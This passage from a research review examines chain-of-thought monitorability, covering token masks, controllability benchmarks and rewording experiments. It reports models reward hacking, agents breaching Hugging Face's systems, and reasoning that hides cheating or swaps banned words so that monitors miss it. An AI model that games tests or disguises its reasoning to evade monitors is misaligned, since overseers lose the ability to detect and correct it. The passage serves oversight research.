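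Monitors have caught models writing phrases such as "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's analysis of the incident, as reported in *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), indicated that a monitor reading the agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

A model's written reasoning may still be impossible to understand, since the model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models rarely do this because they learned to write from human text. They list several developments, not including token masks, that could make reasoning harder to understand: heavier training on outcomes alone, training that grades the reasoning itself, training on answers that also changes the reasoning, and new architectures that reason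 without words.

### Readable text and complete text

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes separate measures for two aspects of monitorability. Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is how much of the necessary reasoning the text contains. A constraint can improve one and damage the other.

The main argument for constraints is that they could make reasoning easier to read. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that users may find reasoning useful for oversight only if it is in their own language. Telling a model which language to use often failed. When the researchers told a 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model to think in French about competition mathematics, it wrote at least 96% of its chains of thought in English for ten of the eleven question languages. Supplying an opening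 sentence in the requested language raised the share of chains in that language from 46% to 98%, averaged over all eleven languages, though accuracy fell. A mask that permits only the right script might have a similar effect. However, the researchers did not measure whether readers caught more mistakes or misconduct.

The main argument against constraints is that a monitor may miss more misbehavior. In the earlier example, the agent wrote "tidy" because a mask blocked "delete", so its supervisor could still read the text but no longer got a warning from it. Reasoning can also look innocent when no words are banned. Jia and colleagues, who trained models to repair faulty code, describe one way a model can cheat. It submits a table of the answers that the visible tests expect, while its chain of thought describes an ordinary search for the bug, so a monitor that looked only for suspicious words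 would find none.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes missing information and poor legibility from errors by the monitor. It treats missing information as the most serious problem because no monitor can recover what the text doesn't contain. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) supports this. Its models learned to exploit rewards that didn't match the stated task, and the monitor's errors were mostly failures to detect the cheating. Replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one raised two detection scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1, by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average. On coding tasks, the monitor did better when the reasoning stayed long and included a draft of the solution than when it shrank to short, uninformative phrases.

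### Masking, instructing and training

A mask doesn't change the model's weights, and it stops affecting new text when the developer turns it off. Compliance under a mask is therefore almost no evidence of the model's own ability to control its wording. In the Taboo study by Candussio and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B avoided the forbidden words in 34.0% of its descriptions when it hadn't been told about them, and in 98.5% under a fixed mask.

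Researchers use instructions to measure controllability, a model's ability to decide what appears in its chain of thought, because following them depends on the model itself. A model that can leave out a word on request might also be able to leave out evidence of misconduct if it had a reason to.

Only training gives a model a lasting incentive to write differently. Penalising certain reasoning during training changes the weights in favour of whatever avoids the penalty, and the change persists after training ends. In past experiments, penalising particular strings has led models to substitute others while solving the task in the same way.

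Developers can apply this kind of pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses an OpenAI report on unintentional grading of the chain of thought during training. OpenAI has committed not to optimise its leading models' reasoning directly.

Training doesn't always make reasoning harder to monitor, though. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares three ways of training models to reason more briefly. It also describes an earlier experiment in which a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, although models learned to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Jia and colleagues made shortcuts and cheating more visible in the reasoning by changing the training updates, without grading the wording. The objective in *Monitorability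 Is Trainable* improved monitorability even in models that had already lost some of it.

The distinction between masking and training no longer holds if a developer leaves a mask on while training the model. The updates would then reinforce whatever wording succeeded under the mask, and some of that wording could persist after the mask is removed. This is an inference from how such training works, since none of these studies tested it.

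### What happens when models are told how to reason

The main benchmark for controllability is CoT-Control, which Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published in 2026. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes the results. The benchmark has more than 13,000 tasks. Each pairs a problem in science, general knowledge, software or tool use with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding a keyword relevant to the problem. The score is the share of chains of thought that comply with the instruction.

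Thirteen reasoning models scored between 0.1% and 15.4% on following instructions about their reasoning. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking an instruction, then kept breaking it. They controlled their answers much better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, followed 2.7% of instructions about its reasoning and 61.9% of those about its output, according to figures the LessWrong user abhayesian quotes from the benchmark's paper.

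Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but control fell as models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold while a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model was learning mathematics by reinforcement learning. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly. OpenAI finds these results reassuring, because models that can't follow a simple rule about their reasoning may also be unable to disguise it. It also says that nobody yet knows why control is so low or whether it will stay low.

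Models' difficulty following instructions about their reasoning may be easy to remove. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) trained four open models on 240 examples of reasoning that followed instructions. The models' average score on a 900-question part of CoT-Control, where most instructions differed from those in training, rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. Avoiding chosen words was among the skills that improved most. Scores also rose across successive OpenAI models that were not part of this experiment, from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2.

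abhayesian reports a similar gain from an even simpler change, found by an automated research system at Redwood Research. The system trained a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity at every token. It raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance with unfamiliar formatting instructions from 1.6% to 14.3%, about as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. Most of the effect came from the model paying more attention to the part of the prompt that described the format. This suggests that models can already control their reasoning to some extent but tend to overlook the request. The result is preliminary, because nobody reviewed the code in detail, and the vector also made the model wordier and more prone to broken output.

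Neither experiment showed that greater control made models harder to monitor. One of Nishimura-Gasparian's examples shows how a model could control its wording and still be monitored. GPT-OSS-20B had to solve a problem about Heisenberg's uncertainty principle without writing "uncertainty", and it managed this by never naming the principle. A search for the word would find nothing, but a monitor that knows physics could probably still recognise the principle from the working. In another case, a trained version of GPT-OSS-120B obeyed an instruction to put "meow" between its words but produced no coherent reasoning for a monitor to read.

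### Leaving things out and adding them

In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) directly compared controllability with monitorability in twelve models, including Qwen3-32B, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They gave each model eight kinds of instruction. Two prohibited either a specified word or all first-person expressions. Three required additions, such as a number before each sentence. The other three changed the style to capitals, Spanish or a spelling that replaces letters with digits. In six tests, they also had a monitor predict facts about each model's behaviour from its chain of thought.

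In one test, the monitor had to identify the theorems a model had used to solve a physics problem. Models that were better at the six addition and style tasks tended to be easier to monitor (rank correlations from 0.29 to 0.74), while those better at omitting a word (−0.55) or avoiding the first person (−0.37) tended to be harder to monitor. The pattern was similar but weaker when the monitor had to detect the influence of a hint in the prompt, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.43 for addition and style, −0.35 for omitting a word and −0.13 for avoiding the first person.

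The other four tests did not show this clear split. Two showed mostly weak associations. In a third, on misleading claims about a missing image, suppression had weak negative correlations with monitorability and the other skills had mixed ones. In the fourth, on bad moral advice in the prompt, every kind of control was correlated with higher monitorability.

These correlations are weak evidence. With twelve models, a rank correlation needs a magnitude of at least about 0.59 to be statistically significant, and neither of the negative correlations for physics is that large. Monitorability on the physics test also ranged only from 0.87 to 0.96, so small measurement errors could change the order of the models. GLM-5.2 doesn't fit the pattern. It was the best of the twelve at both suppression tasks, yet it scored 0.94 on the physics test and highest of all on the moral advice test.

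The correlations also compare different models, so they don't show how obeying a ban affects a single model's reasoning. Van Deventer and colleagues don't claim that skill at suppression causes concealment. Their results do weaken the simple rule that more control means less monitorability, and the team recommends reporting suppression separately.

### A real mask on the first word

The same study includes one of the few tests of a token mask inside a chain of thought. Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think begin almost every chain with "Okay" or "Alright". Even when the prompt contained an instruction about the reasoning, these two words together had 99.84% of the first token's probability in Qwen and 99.77% in OLMo. Van Deventer and colleagues masked both words at that position, which left an allowed mass Z of about 0.002, and then let the models generate the rest without the mask.

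Average compliance with the eight instructions, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.08 to 0.25 for Qwen and from 0.03 to 0.23 for OLMo. The gain was especially large for reasoning in Spanish.

| Instruction | Qwen3-32B: no mask | Qwen3-32B: first word masked | OLMo-3.1-32B: no mask | OLMo-3.1-32B: first word masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason in Spanish | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| Write in capitals | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
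| Avoid the first person | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Omit a given word | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

A very low Z didn't force either model into an evasive detour here, presumably because the opening word carries no content and almost anything can replace it. Masking one token and adding an instruction may therefore be enough to keep the reasoning in a language the supervisor reads, without restricting every later step. However, the experiment measured only compliance, and no monitor was given the masked reasoning.

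### What a mask would probably do

The predictions in this part are inferences. A mask that keeps reasoning in a familiar script should make the reasoning easier to read and rarely remove information, if the model can reason well in that language. If it can't, Z will often be low, and the model may produce the broken words seen in lipograms. The mask should also allow mathematical notation and code, which both the model and the monitor need.

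A ban on words associated with misconduct is riskier. On a hard task, the model still has to write down its intermediate steps, so the information should still appear in different words, and the main danger is that the monitor fails to recognise it. On an easy task, the model may not need to write down the step that would reveal the misconduct. A ban could then remove the only warning without changing what the model does.

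Yan and colleagues give some idea of how much rewording affects monitoring. They trained a small monitor, OwlSight, on Qwen3.5-4B and tested it on 15,971 chains of thought covering eleven kinds of behaviour. They then rewrote the chains to weaken the cues it was looking for, without changing the meaning or outcome. They scored the monitor from 0 to 100 by multiplying the share of relevant cases it caught by the share of other cases it correctly passed.

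| Text given to the monitor | Specific description of the behaviour | General description |
|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning | 69.6 | 66.8 |
| Shortened, with redundant steps removed | 65.5 | 60.8 |
| Reworded to weaken the cues | 63.5 | 56.4 |

If a monitor were equally accurate on the cases it should flag and the cases it should pass, the largest fall would take it from about 82% correct to 75%. The fall was also uneven across categories. With general descriptions, the scores for invented facts, privacy leaks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) changed by less than 4 points, so the other eight categories, which include deception and sabotage, must have lost about 14 points on average. A monitor that relies on meaning evidently still works after a good deal of rewording, but it may lose more accuracy where intentions matter most.

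Masks that shorten the reasoning could also remove information that a monitor needs. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that longer chains of thought are generally more monitorable, and deleting supposedly redundant steps also lowered OwlSight's scores. A ban on "Wait" might make reasoning harder to monitor if it made the model stop checking its work. However, DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought than the corresponding Gemma model and was about as easy to monitor, so length alone doesn't determine monitorability.

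One advantage of a mask over a training penalty is that the software can record every word it blocks. If the model gave "delete" a probability of 0.9 and the mask blocked it, the log could show "delete" next to its replacement, "tidy". A monitor with access to the log would then see the warning sign that is missing from the text. A developer who only wants to hide offensive words from users can more simply filter the displayed copy and give the monitor the original.

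### The experiment nobody has run

Yan and colleagues come closest to a direct test because they ran the same monitor on the original and reworded versions of the same reasoning. But they made the changes after the text was finished, whereas a mask acts during generation and so can also change whether the model misbehaves.

A direct test would give the same monitor masked and unmasked chains of thought from tasks where researchers can establish misbehaviour without reading the reasoning. In the code repair task, for example, a submitted table of expected answers would pass the visible tests and fail hidden ones. The researchers would need at least four conditions:

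- no constraint;
- a mask on words that tend to reveal the misbehaviour;
- a mask on unrelated words that lowers Z about as much;
- an instruction to avoid the revealing words, with no mask.

Comparing the two masks would separate the effect of losing revealing words from the general disruption caused by low Z. If the software used the same random numbers for the masked and unmasked chains, they would be identical until the first veto, so researchers could see where they diverged. The researchers should count missed cases and false alarms separately, and report how often the model misbehaved in each condition. Otherwise, a mask that prevented some misbehaviour could be mistaken for one that hid it.

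The test would also need a good monitor and many examples. OwlSight scored only 18 out of 100 on specific descriptions of reward hacking even with the original text, so any further drop would be hard to measure. Researchers would need about 540 misbehaving chains of thought per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 82% to 75%. They could then give the monitor the list of banned words, and later the log of vetoes, to see how much of any loss it could recover.
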